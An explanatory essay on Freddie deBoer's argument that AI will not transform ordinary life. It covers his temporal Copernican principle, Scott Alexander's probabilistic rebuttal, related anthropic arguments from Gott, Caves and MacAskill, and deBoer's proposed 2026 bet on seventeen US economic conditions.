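# Freddie deBoer's AI skepticism: the temporal Copernican principle, Scott Alexander's reply and the 2026 wager

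## What does Freddie deBoer claim about AI and about the times we live in?

Freddie deBoer is an American essayist who argues that artificial intelligence will not remake ordinary life. More generally, he argues that people should presume they do not live at a turning point in human history until they have strong evidence that they do. He calls this presumption the temporal Copernican principle. Since 2024 he has defended both positions in his Substack newsletter, mostly against writers who expect AI to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In February 2026 he offered one of them, Scott Alexander, a bet that the US economy would stay "normal" for three years.

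DeBoer came to the subject from education and politics. He has a doctorate in English from Purdue University, and his books include *The Cult of Smart* (2020) and *How Elites Ate the Social Justice Movement* (2023). Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, formerly Slate Star Codex. He also helped produce AI 2027, a scenario that tries to forecast a few years of AI progress.

### The temporal Copernican principle

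Cosmologists use "Copernican principle" for the assumption that humans do not observe the universe from a privileged place. It is named after Copernicus, who helped to overturn the belief that the Earth sits at the centre of the universe. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), deBoer applies the idea to time, arguing that we should not assume we live in a privileged period. His immediate target was the historian Yuval Noah Harari, but he also named Alexander, OpenAI's Sam Altman and "every tech company CEO" among those who violate this principle.

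Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years, give or take 50,000. DeBoer supposes that they will last another 50,000, for a total of 300,000, which he calls conservative because the true span could be a million years or more. A lucky person lives for 100 of those years. DeBoer asks how likely it is that such a short period overlaps with the most important period in human history, or even with a particularly important one. He puts a 100-year life at 0.33% of the total, but the correct figure is 0.033%, as Alexander pointed out in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (September 2024). The correction helps deBoer, since by his reasoning it makes the coincidence ten times less likely.

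The calculation works only if important periods are equally likely to fall anywhere in those 300,000 years, which Alexander denies. DeBoer considers one objection, that far more people are alive now than in any earlier age. He answers that people exaggerate this, and that only about 7% of all humans who have ever lived are alive today. But 7% is about 21 times the 0.33% he got by counting years, and about 210 times the corrected figure.

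DeBoer also bases the principle on psychology. He argues that because we each experience the world through our own consciousness, we come to think that our own time must be special. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, published by early August 2025, he added a second motive: many people are dissatisfied with modern life and long for a clean break with it. He compared the AI boom to earlier expectations of a new age, including the Xhosa cattle-killing, in which a teenage girl's prophecy led her people to slaughter their herds, causing a famine.

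That essay drew a sharp objection in *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 4, 2025*, a thread on the forum The Motte. The writer of the opening post agreed with deBoer that much of the talk about language models was overheated and thought his diagnosis plausible, but called it irrelevant. C. S. Lewis used the term Bulverism for explaining why someone is wrong before showing that they are wrong. The objection seems right as far as it goes. If people in every age believe theirs is the decisive one, their belief is poor evidence, and deBoer may fairly discount it, but the bias doesn't bear on whether the belief is true this time.

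DeBoer writes that we could be living in a special time, but that this is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. The principle therefore sets where an argument should start and how much evidence it should take to change someone's mind, but it can't settle the question by itself.

### The slowdown after 1970

DeBoer also argues that material progress has already slowed, a claim that doesn't depend on his arithmetic about 300,000 years. He takes it from the economist Robert J. Gordon, whose book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) he repeatedly recommends, and gives his fullest account in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring* (2026). Gordon argues that between roughly 1870 and 1970, a cluster of inventions changed the basic conditions of life: electricity, indoor plumbing, the internal combustion engine, the telephone, refrigeration, antibiotics and commercial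 flight. In his view, nothing before or since comes close, and a country can make such gains only once. Once a household has electricity, for example, it can only get better appliances.

In a long footnote to *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, his reply to Alexander, deBoer illustrates this by imagining one American who travels in time from 1910 to 1960 and another who travels from 1960 to 2010. These are his figures.

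| | 1910s | 1960 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor plumbing | Very likely none | Almost all homes | Almost all homes |
| Electricity at home | Almost certainly none | Vast majority of homes | Almost all homes |
| Telephone | 10% of households | 90% of households | Almost everybody |
| Car | Horse and cart for short trips | Over 80% of households | 90% of households |
| Deaths in the first year of life | About 15% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
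| Life expectancy, men | 45 to 50 | Over 65 | About 76 |
| Life expectancy, women | 50 to 55 | About 73 | 81 |

The first traveller finds a transformed world, while the second finds better versions of what he already had, plus the internet, which deBoer considers a refinement of older ways of communicating.

Some of deBoer's figures are unreliable. In *The Indoor Plumbing Test* (2025) he writes that most American homes had no indoor plumbing until the 1960s, but nearly all of them had it by 1960. The error does little harm to his argument, because either date falls within Gordon's century. The infant mortality comparison depends on the measure and the starting figure. Deaths per 1,000 births fell by 124 in the earlier half-century and by only 20 in the later one, but the proportional falls were close, at 83% and 77%. In the *Long Boring* essay deBoer puts the 1900 rate at 10%, not 15%, which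 would make the earlier fall 74%, slightly smaller than the later one.

DeBoer replies that if infant deaths have fallen little in recent decades because there are few left to prevent, that "kind of proves the point", because earlier generations made most of the progress. This does support Gordon's idea of gains that come only once. But it also means that the line on the chart can go flat because a problem is nearly solved, which is no sign that people have become worse at inventing things.

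Economists' main objection to Gordon concerns measurement. GDP records what people pay for, so a free map or video call adds little to it, however much its users value it. The economic historian Joel Mokyr has argued that statistics designed for an economy of steel and wheat miss much of what an information economy produces. Gordon replies that the statistics missed even more in the earlier period, because they never captured most of the value of clean running water or of a child's survival. Chad Syverson, another economist, found in 2017 that plausible values for free digital goods fall well short of the output the United States lost when productivity growth slowed after 2004, so the slowdown looks real. Mokyr's other objection is harder to answer. He argues that better scientific instruments and computers speed up research itself, so a slow half-century is a poor guide to the next one.

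DeBoer uses the slowdown effectively against charts that show human progress as an ever-steeper curve. He notes that there was far more change in the fifteen years from Sputnik to Apollo 17 than in the fifteen from the first iPhone to the iPhone 14. Alexander estimated that about 35% of all growth in total factor productivity (the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain) has still come within deBoer's lifetime. DeBoer granted the figure for the sake of argument, but answered that growth had slowed and might well slow further. However, someone can expect a great deal from AI without believing in a smooth curve if they think it is another invention as important as electricity. Gordon's history doesn't rule that out.

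DeBoer's view of the century from 1870 to 1970 is also hard to reconcile with his principle. If that century was as extraordinary as he says, anyone who applied the principle in 1900 would have been badly wrong, and the most exceptional period in 300,000 years of human history ended about a decade before he was born.

### Four claims about AI

DeBoer separates his skepticism from fear of AI. In *No, I Mean It*, a follow-up to the plumbing essay, he groups people who expect AI to destroy humanity with those who expect paradise, because both think it will change everything. His own view mixes four claims that need different evidence, about what language models can do, the economy, daily life and the judgement of history.

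DeBoer's position has changed most on what language models can do. These are systems such as ChatGPT, trained on huge amounts of text to produce fitting responses. Early in 2025, in a version of the plumbing essay for The Free Press, he called their abilities "remarkably limited" and said they could gather and summarise information, but no better than an educated adult. In *The Rage of the AI Guy* he went further, writing that language models do not reason at all and citing ChatGPT's defeat at chess by a 1970s games console. He added that they can't be used for critical work because they sometimes invent facts, however rarely. One commenter in the Motte thread replied that AI had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is hard to do by parroting. In the later *Long Boring* essay, deBoer conceded that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, "has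 genuinely transformed how programmers write software". The year before, he had described a plausible future in which coding assistants stayed limited to editing and tidying.

He now relies more on the argument that such abilities matter less than people think. As he puts it, bits are easy and atoms are hard. He argues that language models produce text, images and code, which the world already had in excess, while the shortages that hurt people are of housing, energy and medical treatment. Code cannot insulate a house, and he sees no demonstrated route from a model that writes software to a cure for pancreatic cancer.

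DeBoer expects AI to have a modest effect on the economy. In the Free Press piece he allows for gradual productivity gains, like those from ordinary software. In a long footnote to *The Rage of the AI Guy*, he describes a bust in which revenue lags behind investment, large firms find the models too unreliable for core tasks, and share prices tumble. He offered this as one plausible outcome, not a firm forecast. In 2026 he simply observed that growth had stayed at about 2% through the years of language models, whereas the journalist Ezra Klein talks of 20%. "Wake me up when that changes," he wrote. He based the wager on this claim, which is the easiest of the four to check. In a passage that Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*, he wrote that economic terms are "more-or-less objective and measurable".

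DeBoer seems to care most about daily life. He wrote in 2025 that human life in ten years will be "more or less the same as it is today", and that he would put money on it. He expects people will still do chores they hate and wait for crowded trains. As a test, he proposes spending one month without language models and another without indoor plumbing, including everyone else's, and then saying which was harder.

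Almost anyone would miss the toilet more than AI, but it is less clear what follows from that. A reader who grew up in rural China with a brick privy, a hand pump and no electric light replied under *No, I Mean It* that life without plumbing was unpleasant but he would still have been himself, whereas without the information age he would have had a different mind. People have also had a century to build their homes and cities around plumbing, while most of them first tried AI a few years ago. The comparison measures how much they depend on each today, so it is a fair reply to anyone who says that AI already matters more than electricity, but a weaker reply to a forecast about 2035.

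DeBoer also wrote in 2024 that in 25, 50 or 500 years, people will almost certainly not look back on the 2020s, or on the first half of this century, as a key inflection point. He tends to treat this as if it followed from his claim about daily life, but it doesn't, because a period can be ordinary to live through and still shape history. One reader objected under the original post that nuclear weapons had made it possible to wipe out civilisation in an hour. Those weapons didn't change how anyone cooks dinner.

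### What he grants

DeBoer concedes more than his tone suggests. In the *Mundane Universe* essay he called drug discovery one of the very few areas where excitement about machine learning might be justified, and in 2026 he credited AI with "real if modest contributions" to protein folding and drug screening. These concessions fit awkwardly with his argument about bits and atoms, because drugs are physical products. He accepts that technology has devastated particular groups of workers and that language models could do so again, though he doubts predictions of mass unemployment. He also accepts that language models affect culture, mostly for the worse. He cites endless machine-made filler online, people who grow too attached to chatbot companions, and other social consequences that he doesn't specify.

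DeBoer does expect the world to change. If any technology is about to revolutionise some part of life, he would bet on biomedical science, probably genetic engineering, though he also likes to cite the Human Genome Project as a revolution that experts promised and that never came. He could even imagine a significant share of humanity spending nearly all its time in virtual reality within a decade or two, which would be a very large change in daily life.

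DeBoer would change his mind about AI if he could see it change things. "Show me," he wrote in *The Rage of the AI Guy*. He gave the example of the car, writing that within a quarter of a century of its becoming a mass consumer product, anyone who stepped outside could see what it had done to the American landscape. He admitted in the same passage that language models are still very early in their history. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the same period for language models would end in 2047.

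## Do the odds tell against living at a turning point in history?

DeBoer's corrected odds of about 1 in 3,000 assume that importance is spread evenly across the years, and Alexander mostly attacks that assumption in his reply. He tries deBoer's method on past events, then counts by people and by technological progress instead of by years. Counting in these ways makes a turning point in one's own lifetime look far more likely.

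### Two checks against the past

In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Alexander thinks this was probably the closest humanity has come to destroying itself in 300,000 years, and it happened in deBoer's lifetime. He adds that the biggest climate shock of those 300,000 years did too. If such events were equally likely at any time in that period, each would have had a 1-in-3,000 chance of happening in deBoer's lifetime.

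Both examples have weaknesses, some of which Alexander admits in his footnotes. The Cuban missile crisis, about two decades before deBoer was born, may have been worse than the Petrov incident. The climate changed more about 130,000 years ago, though over several thousand years, so Alexander claims only that today's change is the biggest of the past few millennia. He also chose both examples already knowing their dates. But his point doesn't depend on them. Nobody could have built a nuclear weapon in 184,500 BC, so a nuclear near miss was always more likely in the twentieth century than in that one.

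### Years, people or progress

A reference class is the set of cases in which someone assumes an event is equally likely to occur when calculating its odds. Alexander uses three reference classes in an argument loosely based on one by the philosopher Toby Ord.

Alexander thinks deBoer is completely right about asteroid strikes, which are equally likely in any year. The chance that the biggest one in human history hits during a given 100-year life is 0.03%. To estimate when the greatest playwright lived, it makes more sense to count people than years, and by deBoer's own figure for the share of people alive today, the chance that the greatest is alive now is 7%. For inventions and their consequences, Alexander counts techno-economic progress, so a century with as much progress as the previous thousand years gets as much of the probability as that whole period. He thinks this is the right way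 to predict things like nuclear weapons, global warming or a singularity.

Progress has no obvious unit, so Alexander first tries world output, which he puts at about $40 trillion a year when deBoer was born and $120 trillion in 2024. By subtraction, two-thirds of all economic growth has happened in a little over forty years. He doesn't trust that figure, because it makes recent gains look too important. A tractor that raises a harvest from 10,000 bushels to 10,100 adds more corn than an Agricultural Revolution that raised it from 10 to 100, but nobody would call the tractor the bigger advance. He therefore measures growth on a logarithmic scale, which gives every doubling the same weight.

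If G is world output, in trillions of dollars, at the point where the count begins, the share of logarithmic growth in deBoer's lifetime is

ln(120/40) ÷ ln(120/G)

The numerator is about 1.10. With G at 0.5, or $0.5 trillion, the denominator is 5.48 and the share is 20%, the figure Alexander reports without giving his starting point. With G at 0.004, or $4 billion, the denominator is 10.31 and the share falls to about 11%. At $1,000 a head, $0.5 trillion is the output of 500 million people, roughly the world's population in the sixteenth century, and $4 billion is the output of 4 million, roughly the number alive before farming. Both values of G are only illustrations, but the share can nearly halve depending on when human progress is assumed to begin.

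Alexander then uses total factor productivity, the measure people usually cite to show that progress has slowed since the mid-twentieth century. From eyeballing a paper, he estimates that 15% of the measure's logarithmic growth has come in deBoer's lifetime. He takes that as his best guess for the chance that the most exciting technological advance in history so far happened in that time. Because the measure reflects the slowdown, his estimate already partly accounts for deBoer's complaint.

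### From 15% to 30%

Alexander takes his definition of "singularity" from the economist Robin Hanson, who uses the word for an economic change as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. There have been two such changes, so Alexander doubles his 15% and gets about a 30% chance of another in our lifetime. As a check, he notes that the Industrial Revolution was three or four lifetimes ago.

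Doubling 15% gives the expected number of revolutions, 0.3, which isn't quite the chance of getting at least one. If the two are independent and each has an 85% chance of falling outside the lifetime, the chance that both do is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, which leaves about a 28% chance that at least one falls within it.

The starting point matters more. Anyone who counts the Agricultural Revolution as one of the two cases has to measure progress from before farming. On the output figures, that means something like the $4 billion baseline, and the chance of at least one revolution drops to about 20%. Productivity statistics don't reach back to the first farmers. The 15% also covers the forty-odd years deBoer has lived so far, while his own 0.03% covers a century. Alexander dismisses such problems because they change the result by no more than a factor of two or three, but that is a large change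 to a figure of 30%.

The 28% is also calculated from past progress, so it is not yet a forecast. Strictly, it is the chance that at least one of the two revolutions fell in deBoer's lifetime, for someone who has forgotten when they happened, and in fact neither did. Applying it to the future assumes that revolutions keep arriving at the same rate per unit of progress, and that the coming decades will bring as much progress as the last four did. Two revolutions are very little evidence for the first assumption, and Gordon's slowdown is a reason to doubt the second. If progress halves, the expected number of revolutions falls from 0.3 to 0.15 and the chance of at least one falls to about 14%. That helps deBoer's case, but 14% is still hundreds of times his 0.03%. Someone who projects slow growth for decades has also partly assumed the answer, because a singularity would itself be a burst of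 growth.

### Ordinary times

In his rejoinder, deBoer didn't defend the calculation. He wrote that we are "definitionally more likely to live in ordinary times than extraordinary" ones. He also objected that, under Alexander's scheme, people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had as much reason as we do to think their times extraordinary, although Alexander seems to believe the present matters more.

If "extraordinary" means rare, the first point is true of a period picked at random. But we know which period we live in. Most days aren't Christmas, but someone who knows today is 24 December won't put the odds of Christmas tomorrow at 1 in 365. Rarity gives a starting figure for someone with no other information, and even that figure depends on whether they count years, lives or inventions.

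The objection about earlier decades is better, though deBoer chose odd examples. The 1810s were part of the Industrial Revolution, and of the other two decades, one falls just before Gordon's great century and the other within it, so people then had good reason to think their times were extraordinary.

He is right that Alexander's method doesn't single out the present. It gives every recent lifetime a fairly high chance of a revolution, but at 28%, most lifetimes will pass without one. The chance of seeing none over three and a half lifetimes is about 32%, so the absence of a third revolution since the steam engine doesn't undermine Alexander's estimate. But if Alexander believes that the 2020s matter more than the 1910s did, he needs evidence about AI to show it.

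### Gott's rule and the doomsday argument

Alexander also accuses deBoer of "re-inventing anthropic reasoning", the study of what people can infer from existing as particular observers at a particular time. He thinks this reasoning, done correctly, gives no evidence against a singularity and perhaps slight evidence for one. The best-known attempt to apply the Copernican principle to time shows that this claim is too strong.

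The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that his visit came at no special moment in the wall's life, so there was a 50% chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of that life. If so, it would stand for between a third and three times its present age, or from two and two-thirds to 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. *A grim reckoning* (Gott, 1997) retells the story and the general argument, which he had published in *Nature* in 1993. The argument gives 95% confidence that a thing will last for between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. For a species 200,000 years old, that means between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Gott later tested the rule on the 313 world leaders in power on the day the *Nature* paper came out and reported a success rate of 94.55%.

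Under this rule, the chance that something lasts at least another Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y). DeBoer guesses that humanity has 50,000 years left, a fifth of the 250,000 it has already existed. The rule gives humanity an 83% chance of lasting at least that long, so he was justified in calling his guess conservative.

Gott's reasoning about turning points partly supports both Alexander and deBoer. People make discoveries, and most people live in populous centuries, so nobody should be surprised to live in a century full of discoveries. This is close to Alexander's approach of counting by people. But Gott thinks it very unlikely that anyone is born in the century when some discovery guarantees their descendants a billion-year future, because nearly everyone in that lineage would be born afterwards. If you believe in such a discovery, he writes, you should ask, "why am I not already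 one of its products?" DeBoer could use this argument against forecasts that AI will carry civilisation across the galaxy, but not against forecasts of another Industrial Revolution.

The physicist Carlton Caves used the phrase "temporal Copernican principle" long before deBoer, for Gott's assumption that you are not observing something at a special time. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, showed how little follows from it. Half of everything now in progress, from plays to empires, is in the first half of its life, but that is trivial. Once you learn a particular thing's age, your estimate of how long it will last should depend on what you already believed about how long such things last, excluding the durations its age rules out. If you know that a play will run for exactly 100 nights and tonight is the 90th, it has ten nights left, even if you bought your ticket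 at random.

In one of Caves's examples, applying Gott's rule in 1996 gave the Chicago White Sox, without a title since 1917, a 10% chance of winning baseball's World Series by 2005. Giving every team the same chance each year implied 26%. The White Sox won in 2005. One title proves little, but the 26% forecast was more sensible because it drew on knowledge of how baseball works. DeBoer's calculation has the same weakness as Gott's rule. His 0.03% would suit someone who knew only that they were human and had no idea when they were living. We know the date, and we know that the people around us have nuclear weapons and computers.

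The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed a related argument, called the doomsday argument, that uses birth order instead of dates. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) explains that this kind of reasoning assumes that if N humans will ever live, you are equally likely to be any one of them, so each birth rank has probability 1/N. Suppose you think it equally likely that 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live, and then learn that about 100 billion were born before you. That rank is 1,000 times as probable if the total is 200 billion, so you should be 99.9% confident in the smaller number.

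The doomsday argument doesn't help deBoer's case, because it favours an early end to humanity, which would itself be a turning point. Alexander admits that he doesn't know how to use it. He points out that if the world ended tomorrow, 7% of all the people who ever lived would have been right to predict an apocalypse in their lifetimes. That figure measures how surprised we should be if it happened, not how likely it is. Gott's rule, applied to births, gives an estimate of the likelihood. With 100 billion people born so far and perhaps 10 billion more over the next 80 years, the chance that the last human is among those 10 billion is 10/110, or about 9%. Caves's objection applies here too, since the estimate depends on a particular prior belief about how many people there will be. Some philosophers also hold that existing at all is evidence for a world with many people in it, and that this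 cancels the doomsday argument altogether.

### The hinge of history

Among philosophers, William MacAskill of Oxford comes closest to deBoer's position. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), MacAskill asks whether we are among the very most influential people who will ever live. He defines influence as how much good someone can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources now instead of investing them for others to spend later. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. The probability is far lower if humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy.

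Low odds alone aren't enough to reject a claim. Any particular order of a shuffled pack is astronomically unlikely, yet people rightly believe the cards in front of them. MacAskill compares the claim that we live at the most influential time ever to finding the pack in perfect order, where the obvious suspicion is that nobody shuffled it. People notice what is happening around them more easily than what mattered in other ages, and those who want action on a danger have a motive to exaggerate it. So anyone who reaches this conclusion should suspect a mistake in their reasoning. DeBoer's psychological argument is much stronger as a reason to discount a certain kind of evidence, including one's own, than as a diagnosis of his opponents.

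MacAskill had made the case earlier in a forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), and Ord replied in the comments. Ord objected to spreading the probability evenly over an enormous future. Because extinction and a permanent "lock-in" of one group's values can each happen only once, he thinks the probability should decline with time. He suggested Laplace's rule of succession, which says that if something hasn't happened in n periods and you know nothing about its rate, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). After 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens*, that is about 1 in 2,000. If you measure time in human lives instead of years, the coming century is about a twentieth as long as human history so far, and the chance rises to 5%, or 2.5% on a variant that Ord prefers.

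MacAskill answered that the rule produced its conclusion from nothing. By the same rule, the first person ever born should have given herself a 50% chance of being the strongest human of all time. If exactly three people were ever going to live, their chances of being the most influential would add up to 3/4, when they should add up to 1 because one of them has to be. Ord replied that he would use the rule only where the total number of people was radically unknown or where one event rules out later ones. But he conceded a worse problem, that a clean version of his prior gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that the event would not have happened already.

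Ord's precise figures therefore don't deserve much trust, but his more general objection does. Spreading the probability evenly over a vast future makes extinction or lock-in in the next century almost impossible, and it is strange to be so sure of that before looking at the world. Andreas Mogensen also criticised both of MacAskill's main arguments, and in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022) he adds that the definition of influence contains unresolved ambiguities.

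MacAskill supports deBoer's demand for extraordinary evidence, but applies it to the claim that someone alive today is among the million most influential people in a civilisation of trillions. A second Industrial Revolution could transform work and daily life without making that claim true. MacAskill's tiny prior also depends on humanity having a huge future, whereas deBoer allows it only 50,000 more years.

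MacAskill doesn't treat all centuries alike, either. He considers rapid economic growth the strongest argument against his view. If the world economy grew by even 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would reach 10<sup>19</sup> times today's output for every atom in the galaxy, so the present pace has to be a brief exception. A civilisation growing this fast also works through possible inventions quickly, which makes it more likely to hit a critical one. This is much like Alexander's count by progress. MacAskill replies that the argument applies to a period of thousands of years and gives no reason to prefer this century to the next few. In the forum post he put the probability at between 0.1% and 1%, an estimate he called "very made-up and very unstable".

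### How much evidence would it take?

Alexander calls priors "easy-come, easy-go". The chance of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, but a person who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that number at once. DeBoer agrees in principle, since he allows that extraordinary evidence could persuade him. How much evidence is needed depends on its Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable it is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. MacAskill notes that a clinical trial with a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, has a Bayes factor of about 3, and that statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive.

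The table applies those factors to the priors in this dispute. Because these priors are for different claims, the table compares only how hard each is to change.

| Prior | After a factor of 3 | After a factor of 100 | Factor needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million (MacAskill, hinge of history) | 3 in 100 million | 1 in a million | 100 million |
| 0.033% (deBoer, corrected) | 0.1% | 3% | 3,000 |
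| 7% (share of all humans alive now) | 18% | 88% | 13 |
| 28% (Alexander, singularity) | 54% | 97% | 2.6 |

Someone who starts with a prior of 28% needs less evidence than one decent trial provides to think a singularity more likely than not, but someone who starts at 0.033% can see evidence that statisticians call decisive and still be 97% sure that nothing special is going on. So the choice of reference class matters, and Alexander is too casual about how easily evidence overrides priors.

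The Hollywood sign is such good evidence because hardly anyone sees it from a hospital window in another city. But people could have had good reason to feel that history was at a turning point in several periods, and MacAskill lists the birth of Christianity, the Reformation and the two world wars among them. He guesses that at least one of the past hundred centuries would have offered strong-seeming evidence of being the hinge, so the feeling should raise the odds by a factor of at most about 100. Predictions by excited technologists probably deserve a much smaller factor, since people make them about many inventions that turn out to be ordinary. Several years of 10% growth in world output would deserve a much larger one, because the world economy has never grown at anything like that rate.

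## What did deBoer offer to bet, and how did Alexander answer?

In February 2026 deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that AI would "not meaningfully disrupt the economy" by 14 February 2029. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes the offer. DeBoer named no odds, so each man would presumably have staked the same amount. Alexander is an enthusiast for prediction markets, which rest on the idea that people forecast better with money at stake, and deBoer was inviting him to act on that idea.

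DeBoer wanted to bet on economic statistics because nobody has defined "AGI" or "the Singularity" scientifically, which lets people change the criteria later. In a passage that Kling quotes, deBoer argued that if AI is about to transform everything, the data should show mass job losses, exploding productivity, collapsing pay for knowledge workers or extreme concentration of wealth.

DeBoer listed seventeen conditions for a "normal" economy, and he wins the bet only if all of them hold. Manifold, a prediction market where people trade with play money, reproduces the full list in *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* Traders can bet on each condition separately on a companion page, *Will the US economy still be "normal"*. The right-hand column gives the probability they assigned to each condition on 19 April 2026. BLS stands for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

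| Condition for a deBoer win | Chance |
|---|---|
| Unemployment is at most 18% | 89% |
| At least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force | 87% |
| No BLS occupational category has lost half its jobs | 71% |
| Real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% |
| Labour productivity has grown by at most 8% in any year and 20% over three | 78% |
| The S&P 500 is between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level | 87% |
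| Inflation has averaged between -2% and 18% a year | 89% |
| The median Fortune 500 profit margin is between 2% and 35% | 88% |
| The five largest companies make up at most 65% of the S&P 500's value | 91% |
| Professional and business services have lost at most 35% of their jobs | 87% |
| Software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers have together lost at most 45% of their jobs | 85% |
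| Median real pay in computing and mathematical jobs has fallen by at most 60% | 92% |
| Graduates earn at least 30% more than people with only a high-school education | 87% |
| The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is below 0.60 | 92% |
| The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| The top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth | 87% |
| Median household income has fallen by at most 40% relative to the mean | 89% |

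The three-year limits look even wider as yearly rates. They allow GDP to grow by 10.5% a year, about five times its recent pace, or shrink by 11% a year. The S&P 500 could rise by 48% a year and prices by 18%, which would leave prices 64% higher after three years. The tightest economy-wide limit is on productivity, which could rise by 20% over three years, or 6.3% a year.

### Alexander's answer

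Alexander turned down the three-year bet. He replied that his median date for AGI was the early 2030s and that effects this large might take a few more years. He wrote, "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game."

Alexander gave the odds behind this answer in *My AI Opinions*, in June 2026. He defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates the "diffusion gap", his term for the time from AGI until AI actually does half of those jobs. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and 50% that it is under ten.

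Ten years is half the time personal computers took. Alexander estimates that most workers were using them about 20 years after they became invaluable for most jobs, and that AI has so far spread faster. Regulation could lengthen the gap, but AI could shorten it by doing the work that slows companies down, such as connecting itself to their systems and training their staff.

These figures explain why Alexander refused. For AI to do half of all knowledge work by February 2029, AGI would have to arrive very soon and then spread in less than three years. Multiplying his 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and his 25% chance of a short gap gives about 6%, and part of that would fall after the settlement date. Early arrival and fast spread are probably linked, because whatever brings AGI early might also help it spread. But even if early AGI always spread quickly, the chance would be little more than 25%,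 and someone betting at even odds needs 50%. Some of the bet's limits could be broken well before AI did half of knowledge work, but Alexander would have had to think that quite likely to accept the bet.

The 2036 offer is harder to reconcile with Alexander's forecasts. If we interpolate between his figures and treat AGI and diffusion as independent, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that AI does half of knowledge work by February 2036. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031, AI has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s, and GDP "goes vertical" around then or in the early 2040s. He must have expected some of deBoer's limits to be exceeded long before that.

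He may also not have thought through what "the same bet" would mean. If the limits stayed as they were, GDP growth of 3.1% a year would break the 35% ceiling within ten years. A rise of 12.5% a year in the S&P 500 would also break the bet's limits, and the index rose faster than that in the decade to February 2026. An unrevised bet would favor Alexander even if AI did very little, so the two would have had to negotiate new numbers.

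### Was it a retreat?

In an interview with the technology talk show TBPN on 18 February, deBoer accused Alexander of backing down. According to an automated summary of the interview, TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), he called the reply a motte-and-bailey, the trick of making a bold claim and then defending a safer one when challenged. He argued that if people really believed their predictions, 18% unemployment wouldn't seem extravagant.

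The summary is unreliable on two of the figures. It credits Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with forecasting that half of all jobs would disappear within a couple of years. His best-known forecast, from May 2025, was that AI could eliminate half of *entry-level white-collar* jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. Most of that range is below deBoer's limit, so he could win on unemployment even if Amodei's forecast came true.

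The summary also dates deBoer's benchmark of 15% unemployment to the 2008 financial crisis. Unemployment peaked at 10% after that crisis and came close to 15% only in April 2020. DeBoer seems to have known this, since he dated the 15% to "just 5 years ago" in a comment to Kling.

Alexander had stated much the same view before deBoer made the offer. When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, he called it "our scenario" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. But he also gave only about a 20% chance that events would move as fast as the scenario, and wrote that some of the team, himself included, had medians "later in the 2020s or early 2030s". Alexander quoted both remarks in June 2026 to show that he hadn't changed his mind. His current median of 2034 is perhaps a little later than that range, though he may not have been defining AGI in the same way.

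So the charge mostly fails. DeBoer has a better complaint about presentation, because a scenario with a year in its title sounds bolder than a 20% chance. A three-year bet would also have been a much fairer challenge to Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who predicted that same month that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months.

It is also odd for deBoer to treat a ten-year horizon as an evasion. He had already said he would bet money that daily life would be much the same in 2035, and Alexander was offering him nearly that bet.

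The two had not agreed on terms by the time of the interview, and there is no public sign that they did later or that deBoer found someone else to take the bet.

### Wide limits and a single failure

DeBoer would win even if unemployment stood at 17%, GDP had fallen by 29% and a third of professional and business service jobs had disappeared, though hardly anyone would call that economy normal. One Manifold trader refused to bet for this reason, noting that growth just below deBoer's ceiling would be unprecedented but still count in his favour.

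DeBoer's defence is that he had to allow for disasters unrelated to AI. None of the seventeen conditions mentions AI, so a war or a pandemic could lose him the bet. He told Kling that he had found it "genuinely difficult" to set thresholds that such a disaster wouldn't cross. That is a fair reason for choosing 18% when unemployment had recently reached 15%. But thresholds that a pandemic wouldn't cross will also miss any effect of AI smaller than a pandemic's, which includes most of what the two writers disagree about for the next few years.

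DeBoer could instead have excluded disasters or required that a change last. Most of his conditions apply on a single day, so unemployment could reach 25% in 2027 without making him lose the bet, as long as it fell back by February 2029.

### The job-category condition

The condition on occupational categories may instead be far too easy to break. The US government's classification has 23 major groups, such as legal occupations or healthcare support, and 867 detailed occupations, such as interpreters and translators. DeBoer didn't say which he meant. It would be a huge event if a major group lost half its jobs in three years, but a small occupation could lose half without most people noticing.

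Traders on Manifold argued over the wording, and one claimed that the BLS uses "category" for the narrower kind. Kling thought deBoer might have been rash to include the condition at all, since he could lose if one small group fell from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. In *zeshen's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, zeshen took deBoer's side on every condition except this one.

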